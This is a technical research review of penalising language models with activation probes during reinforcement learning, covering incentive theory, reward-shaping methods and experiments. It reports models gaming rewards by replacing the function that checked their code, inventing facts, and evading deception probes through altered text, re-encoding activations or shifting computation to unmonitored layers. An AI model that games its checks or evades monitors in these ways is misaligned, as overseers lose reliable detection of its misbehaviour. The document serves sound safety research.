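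Testing the entropy interpretation would require measuring the policy's entropy on each prompt throughout training. Researchers could then compare EPPO with PPO plus an entropy bonus, with the bonus tuned so that both runs had similar entropy. If EPPO still produced better responses, something other than higher entropy would have to explain the difference.

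## What new incentives does the term create, and do they appear in experiments?

Training can lower a deception probe's score by making the model more honest, as the designers intend. But the model may also behave as before and write different text that happens to score lower. It may write something early in a response that changes its activations on later text. It may re-encode the same text as different activations, or move a computation to layers the probe does not cover. The table shows which kinds of training reward each change.

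| Change that lowers the score | Frozen reading | Live, detached | Live, differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the intended thing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same behaviour, different text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text that alters later activations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-encoding | No | Not directly, but activations can drift | Yes |
| Moving computation to other layers | No | Not directly, but activations can drift | Yes |

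A network's activations on a sentence depend on everything before it, so earlier text can change a later score. "The bridge is safe" might score 0.5 on its own and 0.2 after an accurate summary of the inspection. A frozen copy processes the same context, so freezing doesn't remove this effect. Similarly, if the probe covers only the final answer, every kind of training can reward moving some of the reasoning out of the answer, because that changes the text.

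### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define incentives with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with a node for the agent's decision, a node for its utility and nodes for the other variables, where arrows show what influences what. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its decision can change its utility by changing X. To test this, we replace X by X_d, the value X would have had under some other decision d, and let only the consequences of X change. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

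E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

where U is the utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path shows only that the incentive is possible. Its size depends on the numbers, and at λ = 0 a path through the penalty has no effect.

One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the system has an incentive to change opinions. If its utility is instead the number of clicks predicted from a model of the users' original opinions, changing their actual opinions no longer affects its utility.

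For an activation penalty, the decision is the choice of weights θ. Let h be the trained network's activations, y its text, and h₀ a frozen copy's activations on that text. The paths to the reward are:

- Task reward: θ → h → y → r
- Live penalty: θ → h → c
- Frozen penalty: θ → h → y → h₀ → c

Every reward creates a control incentive on activations, because activations produce the text. A live penalty adds a path from the activations to the reward that bypasses the text, and a frozen reading removes that path. Activations still affect the frozen penalty through the text, and the penalty couldn't deter anything if they didn't. The policy can lower the penalty through this path by writing either honest text or dishonest text that scores low, so the diagram can't distinguish the two.

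### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to cut such paths. The designers name a "delicate" variable that the agent should not use as a means to an end, then train the agent only on the effects of its decisions that do not pass through that variable. To calculate those effects, they set the delicate variable to the value it would have had under a baseline policy, while everything else responds to the actual decision.

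Here the delicate variable is the encoding, meaning how the network turns text into activations. If c(θ,y) is the score that weights θ give to text y, the two objectives are

Live: E[ r(x,y) − λc(θ,y) ]

Path-specific: E[ r(x,y) − λc(θ₀,y) ]

with y drawn from π_θ in both. The path-specific objective, with the starting weights θ₀ as the baseline, is exactly the frozen reading. It rewards a fall in the score only if the fall comes from the text.

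Detached training on a live score falls between the two. At update k, it follows the gradient of E[r − λc(θ_k,y)] with θ_k held fixed inside the score. Each update therefore follows a path-specific objective, but the baseline is the current network, which changes with each update. As in the earlier two-response example, enough drift in the encoding can change which response training favours.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing an incentive to change a variable does not stop the agent from changing it by accident. Their method suits variables that stay roughly stable when nothing rewards changing them. Whether a network's encoding is stable in this sense is an empirical question.

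### A penalty that stopped cheating in every run

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that checked its code. Before this training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. Without intervention, all runs learned to exploit it within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models did so 79% of the time in tests.

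The researchers trained a probe on the base model's activations, using cheating and honest responses to held-out problems from the same dataset. Whenever the probe flagged a response, they subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. They did not differentiate through the probe. In three runs of 200 steps, the trained models cheated 0% of the time in tests. Each run sampled about 51,000 responses, of which at most three were successful cheats.

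The probe was right about 80% of the time during training. A simulated monitor that used the true labels but gave the wrong one 10% of the time did worse: cheating averaged 15% and took over in one of the three runs. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may detect precursors of cheating. The accuracy figures alone don't establish this, because almost no responses in the probe runs were cheats. The 80% accuracy must therefore mean that the probe wrongly flagged about 20% of the non-cheating responses, and it is almost no help in estimating how many cheats the probe would have missed.

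The result also provides little evidence about low-scoring cheats. Training can reinforce only what the model writes, and the model cheated only three times in 51,000 responses, so there were few cheats to reinforce. In some runs with other monitors or other uses of the probe, models learned to cheat and monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, which the researchers considered a possible sign of evasion.

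### A larger test with a worse result

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) is a larger study by the same researchers, with a less encouraging result. It used ten seeds and 400 steps for each version of the programming task. The researchers trained their standard probe on deception datasets unrelated to that task and used its live score as a detached penalty. In most runs with this penalty, the model still learned to cheat, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one.

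A simple calculation suggests that cheating paid from the start. Let C be the reward for passing the tests, F the reward for code that compiles, and wC the penalty. The monitor flags a fraction ρ of cheats and a fraction f of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed with probability p. The average rewards are

Cheating: C + F − wCρ

Honest attempt: pC + F − wCf

so honesty earns more when

w(ρ − f) > 1 − p

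In the study, C was 3 and F was 0.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when cheating began to rise sharply, and the table uses that success rate. For the real monitors, the table also uses error rates measured on responses from outside the monitored runs.

| Monitor | ρ | f | Cheating earns | Honest attempt earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
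| Deception probe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Deception probe, double penalty | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| Language model judging the text | 0.67 | 0.04 | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe trained on this task's cheats | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.38 |

With the deception probe at its standard weight, a model could get more reward by cheating even if it didn't change its text or activations to evade the probe. In that case, λ is below the threshold from the frozen case, so the penalty is too small given the probe's error rate. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues report that when the penalty was light or the probe rarely fired, models learned to cheat despite the penalties, without first learning to avoid the probe.

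Larger penalties suppressed more cheating, but when the researchers doubled the weight and made the penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model ended up writing only incorrect solutions in 40% of runs. This resembles the earlier example at λ = 10, where giving up became the best response.

The probe trained on this task's own cheats suppressed cheating, as expected from the table and as the 2025 post found with a similar probe. The later study therefore doesn't simply overturn the earlier one, and much of the difference between their results may come from how well each probe recognised the particular cheat. However, the researchers tested this probe on easier problems, which also helps honesty.

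### Did the activations move?

Several groups have found that models can change both their text and their activations to evade a detector. The text changed first in Wong and colleagues' programming runs.

The change in activations needs an explanation, because a detached penalty contains no gradient that favours writing the same text with different activations. Shared weights could provide one. The penalty's part of a detached update changes the score of a given text by approximately

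−ηλ ∇c · E[ c ∇log π ]

where η is the step size. This is negative when the weight changes that raise the score also make high-scoring text more probable. We should expect that if the probe detects a feature that helps to produce the unwanted text. Making such text rarer then weakens the feature, which lowers the score on old text too. A probe that captures a real cause of the behaviour may therefore drift more than one that captures a mere correlate.

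To measure drift, the researchers scored the same text with the trained network's activations and the base network's, and took the difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the deception probe's score fell by an average of 0.24. The score from the probe trained on this task's cheats fell by 0.32 in seven new runs, even though the penalty suppressed cheating there, so practice at cheating can't be the only cause of the drift. That probe's score didn't drift when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its training examples.

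Drift also disappeared when the researchers dropped flagged responses from the update instead of penalising them, though some of these runs still learned to cheat through text that the probe missed. Dropping a response removes the part of the update that pushes the model away from high probe scores. The result therefore fits the shared-weights explanation but doesn't prove it, because these runs also trained on a different selection of responses.

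### A probe as the whole reward

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) removed the task reward. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to combine three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A linear probe on the trained model's activations predicted whether an answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

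Training then continued from the same model with the probe's score as the only reward. Over 100 steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The model wrote text that resembled correct solutions, and the probe no longer distinguished it from solutions that were correct. Choosing among 16 answers by score also favours high scores, but those answers still come from the distribution on which the probe was accurate, whereas training on the score moves the model away from that distribution.

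The project provides weak evidence that the internal representation also changed. Before this training, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy. After training, adding it resulted in accuracy 8 percentage points higher than adding a random direction. But each figure comes from about 97 test cases, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points.

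Multiplying the probe's score by the task reward avoided the collapse. The task reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with score c_a therefore beats a wrong one with score c_b whenever

c_a > 0.1c_b

so even a wrong answer with a perfect score loses to any correct answer that scores above 0.1. The first answer in each response was correct 61.1% of the time, against 58.3% with the task reward alone, though the gain was not statistically significant when the researchers counted one response per problem.

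Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried a method that kept the probe's score out of the reward. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores contributed to the update. This still creates an incentive, because a correct response with a low score goes unreinforced, although they describe the method as selection without a reward signal. The average number of answers the model wrote per response fell from 1.83 to 0.91, while accuracy stayed about the same.

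They argue that the probe would be safe as a baseline, where training subtracts the average score of the other responses in the group. They wrote the code but did not run the experiment, so the argument is only theoretical. Since a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, it also can't discourage any behavior.

### Terms outside the reward

Some activation terms are used in training but not in a reward. Wehner and Fritz tested two of these on toxicity in Gemma-3-1B. In one, the base model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. The model was then trained to prefer the least toxic response. The probe scored the base model's activations before training began, so this was a frozen reading. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%, or to 11% when a text classifier picked the pairs instead.

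In the other experiment, the model learned to imitate a fixed set of toxic comments while a differentiated term in the loss penalised the probe's score. Because the text was fixed, the term could not reward choosing different text, and the weights could affect the score only by changing the activations directly. Imitation alone raised toxicity from 22% to 38%, and with the term added it still rose to 35%. The probe used in training became slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96 instead of 0.97.

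This pattern fits a term that rewards re-encoding more than it rewards better behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Wehner and Fritz measured toxicity on 100 prompts with one seed. The difference between 38% and 35% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and even the larger fall from 23% to 14% has a standard error of about 5 points.

Hidden-Align, a method from Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, also puts its term in the loss. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the method takes the last-layer hidden state just before the final answer in each correct one. It then adds to the loss

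0.001 × (1 − average cosine similarity between those states)

Gradients flow through the term, so training pulls the hidden states of correct solutions together, but the term does not raise the reward of solutions whose states are already similar. Adding the similarity to the reward as a detached number would have favoured conventional correct solutions over unusual ones.

Rotating or rescaling all the hidden states together leaves cosine similarity unchanged, so the network gains nothing from two of the easiest re-encodings. It could still gain from others. For example, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but appending the number 3 to both raises it to 0.9, and the output layer can ignore the added number.

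Training with the term also improved accuracy. Compared with the same training without it, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.4% to 41.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 52.0% to 58.2% for one with 4 billion, and from 60.3% to 65.7% for one with 14 billion. The researchers think that the model learns a shared representation of a correct decision that depends less on the route to it. Whatever the reason, a differentiated term on live activations can improve the policy. This term applied only to responses that a checker had already found correct, so lowering it could not make a wrong answer look right.

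### Why the results differ

The model needs a realistic way to earn reward honestly. If it never solves a particular problem, p is 0 and the condition above becomes w(ρ − f) > 1. At w = 1, cheating on that problem earns more reward than honesty unless the monitor is perfect. *Features as Rewards*, by contrast, gave the model a way to earn reward on nearly every false claim, because it could retract claims it could not correct.

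Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by replacing hard problems with easier ones, which raised the untrained model's success rate from 20% to 49%. With no monitor, 60% of runs on the easier set learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the harder one, and cheating began about 70 steps later. Without a penalty, cheating still earned at least as much as honesty on every easier problem, but the model produced more correct solutions for training to reinforce before it discovered the cheat. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps changed the results little.

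A failure may not show up in a short run. In the project by Yeung and Ramaswamy, the probe's average score was 0.55 and the true accuracy was 0.53 after 30 steps, so the probe still looked reliable. By step 60, the score was 0.95 and the accuracy was 0.39. In a second run, which started from an earlier model whose activations the probe had not been trained on, the two had diverged by step 20.

Longer training also gives the model more time to find text that the probe's examples did not cover. Wong and colleagues trained models to write biographies with a reward that gave too much weight to detail, so inventing facts increased the reward. Their hallucination probe detected 68% of biographies with invented facts in its test data but only about 30% of those produced during training. Lowering the probe's threshold, using easier subjects and dropping flagged responses reduced the rate of invention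 by only 9 percentage points. In a medical task where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, similar changes reduced that behaviour by 22 points, to about the level of models trained without the loophole.

Which model's activations the probe reads determines which of these failures are possible. The programming study used activations from the model being trained, so drift could feed back into the reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a reference copy but reloaded it from the latest checkpoint every round, so changes in encoding could still affect the score after a delay. A permanently frozen copy would have prevented this, but the model could still have written wrong solutions that the probe scored as correct.

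## Can a term be designed to keep the intended policy optimal?

Researchers have proposed several designs besides a permanently frozen copy. Some convert an added reward into a form that leaves the task reward's optimal policies unchanged. Others deliberately change which policies are optimal and try to control which ones replace them. Which kind is useful depends on whether the intended policy is already optimal for the task reward.

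### Paying the added reward back

Most work on conversion concerns intrinsic motivation, an extra reward that usually encourages an agent to explore. Such rewards can backfire. An agent that earns reward for unpredictable sights, for example, may spend its time watching a screen of random images. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a remedy called PBIM. The agent collects the added reward F_t as usual at every step t except the last, when it pays everything back. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the added reward on the last step is

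F′_{N−1} = −( F_0/γ^{N−1} + F_1/γ^{N−2} + … + F_{N−2}/γ )

The divisions compensate for the discount on the last step, so the discounted total is zero in every episode. The reward F would have added on the last step drops out.

The same researchers generalised this to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the agent repay earlier. If m_{t,i} is the share of F_i that the agent repays at step t, then

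F′_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} m_{t,i} F_i / γ^{t−i}

The shares subtracted for each reward must add up to 1, and no share can be subtracted before the agent receives that reward. PBIM is the case in which all the subtraction happens on the last step.

Suppose a response has three tokens, a probe penalises them by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and γ is 0.5.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Discounted total |
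|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.35 |
| PBIM | −0.1 | −0.4 | +1.2 | 0 |
| GRM, repaying one step later | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0 |

Under PBIM, the last entry is 0.1/0.25 + 0.4/0.5 = 1.2. Under GRM with a one-step delay, the second token's entry combines its own penalty of 0.4 with a refund of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

The proof assumes that the added reward is "future-agnostic", meaning that F_t doesn't depend on actions after step t. Suppose instead that a designer penalises the first token based on the score of the finished response, and a later reward cancels the penalty. A later token that raises the score then also raises the cancelling reward, so a training method that credits each token only with the rewards still to come would favour high scores. An ordinary probe on each token satisfies the assumption, because a language model's activations on a token depend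 only on the text up to that token.

PBIM also works with a score computed from the network being trained, as long as it adds back the same recorded values that it subtracted as penalties. The total is then zero for every network, which isn't the case with a potential computed from the network being trained, so the objective over weights is the task reward alone. But the converted term no longer deters cheating. It has no effect if training uses only the total reward of each response, and if the score is given only once, on the finished response, PBIM removes it entirely.

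Subtracting the bonus later can also make learning harder. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. With PBIM, the agent never scored, because with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the method subtracts about 23,000 times the first bonus. GRM did best with a delay of one step but still did significantly worse than the unconverted bonus. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the subtracted amount doesn't grow with the delay.

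### Correcting only the changes that matter

The same 2025 paper introduced ADOPS, which adjusts an added reward F only where it would change whether an action is better or worse than the current policy's average. Let V_r be the average task return from a state under the current policy, and Q_r the task return after a particular action. V_F is the average return from the added rewards. ADOPS computes

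Ω = V_r − Q_r + V_F − γV_F(s′) − F

and adds a correction to F. The correction is min(0, Ω − ε) if Q_r is below V_r, and max(0, Ω) otherwise, where ε is a tiny positive number.

Take the honest program from the earlier example, with a task reward of 0.9 and a score of 0.1, and the hard-coded program, with 1.0 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the penalty alone gives them 0.85 and 0.60, so honesty is optimal. ADOPS changes these values as follows:

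| Current policy | Correction | Honest program | Hard-coded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | Adds 0.25 to the hard-coded program | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Always hard-coded | Subtracts slightly over 0.25 from the honest program | Just under 0.60 | 0.60 |

Hard-coding is never worse than honesty, and it is strictly better whenever the policy sometimes hard-codes. The proof assumes that training won't settle on a policy like "always honest" if a neighbouring policy does at least as well when the current policy is either of the two, and better when it is any mixture of them. Under that assumption, training ends at hard-coding, which was the optimal policy under the original task reward.

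The earlier converse theorem covers only terms that are safe whatever the task reward is, so it doesn't rule out ADOPS, which computes its correction from the task reward. ADOPS can therefore penalise some responses more than others, as long as the best ones stay best. It also drops the future-agnostic assumption, but it needs accurate estimates of the task return and the added return. Since these estimates are poor early in training, Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than the plain exploration bonus.

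### Fading the term to zero

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, took a simpler approach, which they call policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns the value of each action under the task reward and, separately, its value under some outside advice. It then chooses the action that maximises

task value + ξ × advice value

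The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 before training ends. Once it reaches 0, only the task reward matters. In a tiny grid where the advice rewarded every move away from the goal, the agent still learned the shortest route.

Researchers developed PIES after finding a flaw in an earlier method that learned a potential from advice during training. The earlier method's proof assumed that starting the potential at zero was enough to preserve the optimal policy, but the bias in the agent's values depends on the current potential. With misleading advice, the earlier method never found the best route. A corrected version did, but it learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the advice was good.

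On Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues faded an exploration bonus in the same way. The agent did well at first, but it got worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. A term can fade too early even when it is only meant to help learning.

Fading out a deterrent makes the behaviour it was meant to prevent optimal again. Suppose λ falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 100 steps in the programming example. The honest program earns more reward until λ reaches 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, at around step 86, and the hard-coded program earns more after that. By then the model might sample the hard-coded program too rarely to learn it in the remaining steps, but this depends on the training run, and PIES doesn't guarantee it.

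If the honest program also earned a task reward of 1.0, however, a temporary penalty could steer the model to it, and the task reward would not push the model away after the penalty was removed. Other pressures, such as drift or an entropy bonus, still could.

All these methods suit a term meant to speed up learning, because the term can't permanently change which policy is optimal, however inaccurate the score is. If the term is meant to deter cheating, that guarantee is a defect whenever cheating earns the most task reward, because cheating then remains optimal. This is the conflict described earlier between preserving the optimal policy and deterring cheating.

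### Limiting the average score

A designer who wants to move the optimum can set a limit d on the average score instead of choosing λ. Training then solves

max_π min_{λ≥0} [ J_r(π) − λ( E[c] − d ) ]

where J_r is the average task reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ. The weight tends to rise while the average cost exceeds the limit and fall once it doesn't. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports this pattern in a language model trained with a limit on harmfulness. Loosening the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless.

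In the programming example with three responses, the limit determines the best policy. Giving up has a score of 0 and a reward of 0.

| Limit on the average score | Best policy | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Honest half the time, giving up otherwise | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Always honest | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | Honest six times in seven, cheating otherwise | 0.77 |
| 0.8 or more | Always cheating | 0 |

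Any limit above the honest program's score allows some cheating. At a limit of 0.2, λ settles at about 0.14, where the honest and hard-coded programs earn the same penalised reward. To make honesty the only optimum, the designers would have to set the limit to exactly the average score of honest responses, so they need to know how high the probe scores honest text, including text it wrongly flags.

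Limiting the average deception score across many prompts raises another problem, because the model could keep its score low on easy prompts and cheat where cheating earns the most reward. *LACONIC* (2026), which limits average response length, treats the same flexibility as an advantage because a model can use more tokens on hard problems while meeting the overall budget.

Designers can avoid that allowance by penalising each response only for the part of its score above a cutoff of 0.2. The hard-coded program then exceeds the cutoff by 0.6 and the honest program doesn't exceed it, so any λ above 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, makes the honest program optimal. This requires every honest response, and not just their average, to score at or below the cutoff.

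*LACONIC* also warns that a penalty proportional to length keeps rewarding shorter responses whenever λ is positive, and can make them extremely short. Similarly, a penalty proportional to a probe's score can lead the model to keep lowering that score after meeting the limit. If λ temporarily rises above 9 in the example, giving up becomes the best response.

A learned λ doesn't make up for a probe that ranks responses badly, because the policy that meets the limit is optimal for r − λc at the final value of λ. If no fixed λ makes a response optimal, as with the better honest program B in the earlier example, no limit will either.

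With a live score, the limit allows any policy that some network can implement with an average score of at most d. If re-encoding can bring every policy below the limit, the limit rules out no policy, and λ can fall to zero while the model cheats. A falling λ therefore does not prove that the model has become honest.

### Anchoring the activations

Designers can make re-encoding expensive by penalising the distance between the current network's activations and the starting network's on the same text. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) provides a bound that helps to set the size of this penalty. If a score can change by at most L for each unit of change in the activations, then

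|c(h_θ) − c(h_0)| ≤ L ‖h_θ − h_0‖

where h_θ and h_0 are the current and starting activations. For a linear probe, L is the length of its list of coefficients.

Suppose the objective for each response is

r − λc(h_θ) − μ‖h_θ − h_0‖

By the bound, this is at most

r − λc(h_0) − (μ − λL)‖h_θ − h_0‖

If μ is at least λL, no network can earn more reward than its policy would under a frozen reading, however it changes its activations. In the earlier rotation example, L was 1, and at λ = 0.5 a quarter turn raised the cheating network's reward by 3.5. The activation moved from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), a distance of about 7.1, so an anchor with μ = 0.6 would subtract about 4.2 from the reward, more than the rotation gained.

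Squaring the distance, which is common in machine learning, weakens the guarantee. Moving a distance D could then gain at most λLD − μD², which is positive for small D. At the same weights, the largest possible gain is about 0.10, at a distance of 0.42. The squared penalty prevents the large rotation but may still reward a small one.

Training must also backpropagate through the anchor. If the anchor were only a detached number in the reward, it would favour text on which the two networks happen to agree, but it would not pull the activations back on any given text.

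The anchor may also penalise useful learning, because that can require new activations. Suppose a new way to solve a problem raises the task reward from 0.7 to 0.9 but moves the activations by 0.5. At μ = 0.6, the anchor penalty is 0.30, which exceeds the 0.2 gain in task reward, so the change lowers the total reward. A narrower anchor would penalise only |c(h_θ) − c(h_0)|, the change in the probe's score. Its weight has to be at least λ to remove the gain from re-encoding, but the network can then change without penalty in ways the probe doesn't detect.

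Any anchor needs the starting network's activations, so designers could instead compute the probe's score from those activations and put it in the reward. This may not take extra memory, because training with a KL penalty usually keeps a reference model loaded. An anchor is still useful if developers want the probe to keep working on the trained model, though Fel and colleagues found that activations moved fairly little without one. On the number puzzle, the average activation in every model kept a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.97 with the base model's. Models stayed closest to the base when trained with frozen scores or with live scores used in the reward.

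In the programming study by Wong and colleagues, drift was more serious. In one run with a probe that often flagged honest code, the model never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. By step 400, the probe flagged almost nothing, and its average score on the same text had fallen by 0.2. The share of cheats it could detect had dropped from 89% to 48%. An anchored design would have resisted this change but kept the false alarms, because it relies on the starting probe correctly classifying whatever the model learns to write.

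Another option is to update the probe along with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed probes with probes that continue training and probes fitted from scratch after each model update. If the whole residual stream rotates, the labelled examples rotate with it, and a newly fitted probe can find the rotated direction, so the rotation no longer lowers the score. But a differentiated penalty still rewards any encoding that a new probe can't read either, which would be worse for developers than a single outdated probe.

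### Should developers train on internals at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should never train a model on what interpretability tools find. Developers use these tools to detect misbehavior, but training on the findings teaches the model to defeat the tools, so they stop working when developers most need them. Mowshowitz argues that any use of a monitor's findings that affects the model applies some pressure, even repairing a training environment after the monitor reveals a flaw, so detaching the term isn't enough.

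The post's evidence comes from monitors of a model's written reasoning. It carries over only partly to activations, because a detached penalty acts directly on the text a model writes but not on how the model encodes that text. The premise that training teaches a model to defeat the tool is therefore strongest when the penalty reads the activations of the model being trained and gradients flow through it. When the penalty reads a frozen copy's activations, the premise holds only to the extent that the model can find text the probe misjudges.

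The April 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the best reply, from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Nanda points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow this for a model's outputs but forbid it for its internals. Some criteria may also be easier to specify with internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training. Nanda concludes that the risks depend on facts nobody yet knows, so researchers should investigate them.

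The comparison with outputs holds for a frozen reading but not for a live one, where re-encoding can change the reward without changing behaviour. Even where it holds, it can support the opposite conclusion. John Wentworth, whom the same post discusses, accepts the comparison and concludes that training against detectors of bad outputs is also a mistake.

Another objection to Nanda's argument is that developers who train only on outputs can still check the internals, but may have no check left if they train on both. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, addresses this in a comment on the post. He sees no strong principle for allowing training on behaviour but not on reasoning, but he wants developers to keep at least one test, and anything closely similar to it, out of training. He thinks written reasoning is the best candidate. The post itself favours training on some measures and keeping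 others for checks.

How well this works depends on whether the measures make different errors. Suppose two probes each detect 90% of cheats, and training on the first leaves only the cheats it misses. The second still detects 90% of those if the probes' errors are independent, but none if they make the same errors. A change of encoding can also affect every probe on the same layer, including one that training never used. Running the text through a frozen copy of the model would avoid that problem, but this test might share the training probe's errors about text.

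Developers who keep a test in reserve also give up whatever it could have contributed to training. The theory can't determine how large that loss is. But the run in which the probe lost nearly half its ability to detect cheats produced no cheating, so checking the outputs alone would have missed the damage.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, agrees with Mowshowitz about the straightforward version for language models. His *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* defends the approach only for systems that keep beliefs separate from desires and let reward update only the desires, as the brain does in the earlier compassion example.

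This separation removes the direct path from the reward to the activations, but the system can still learn to choose bad actions that score low on the probe. Byrnes made the same point in a footnote added on 13 February 2026. If the system already has one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that doesn't, reward will reinforce the second whenever the system happens to try it. It could also reinforce partial steps towards such a plan.

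Language models lack this separation, so one commenter suggested gradient routing, which would send updates from a probe-based reward only to the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether such weights exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. Even if they existed, prediction errors would keep changing the beliefs that the probe reads, so a fixed probe could still become outdated without any reward for evading it.
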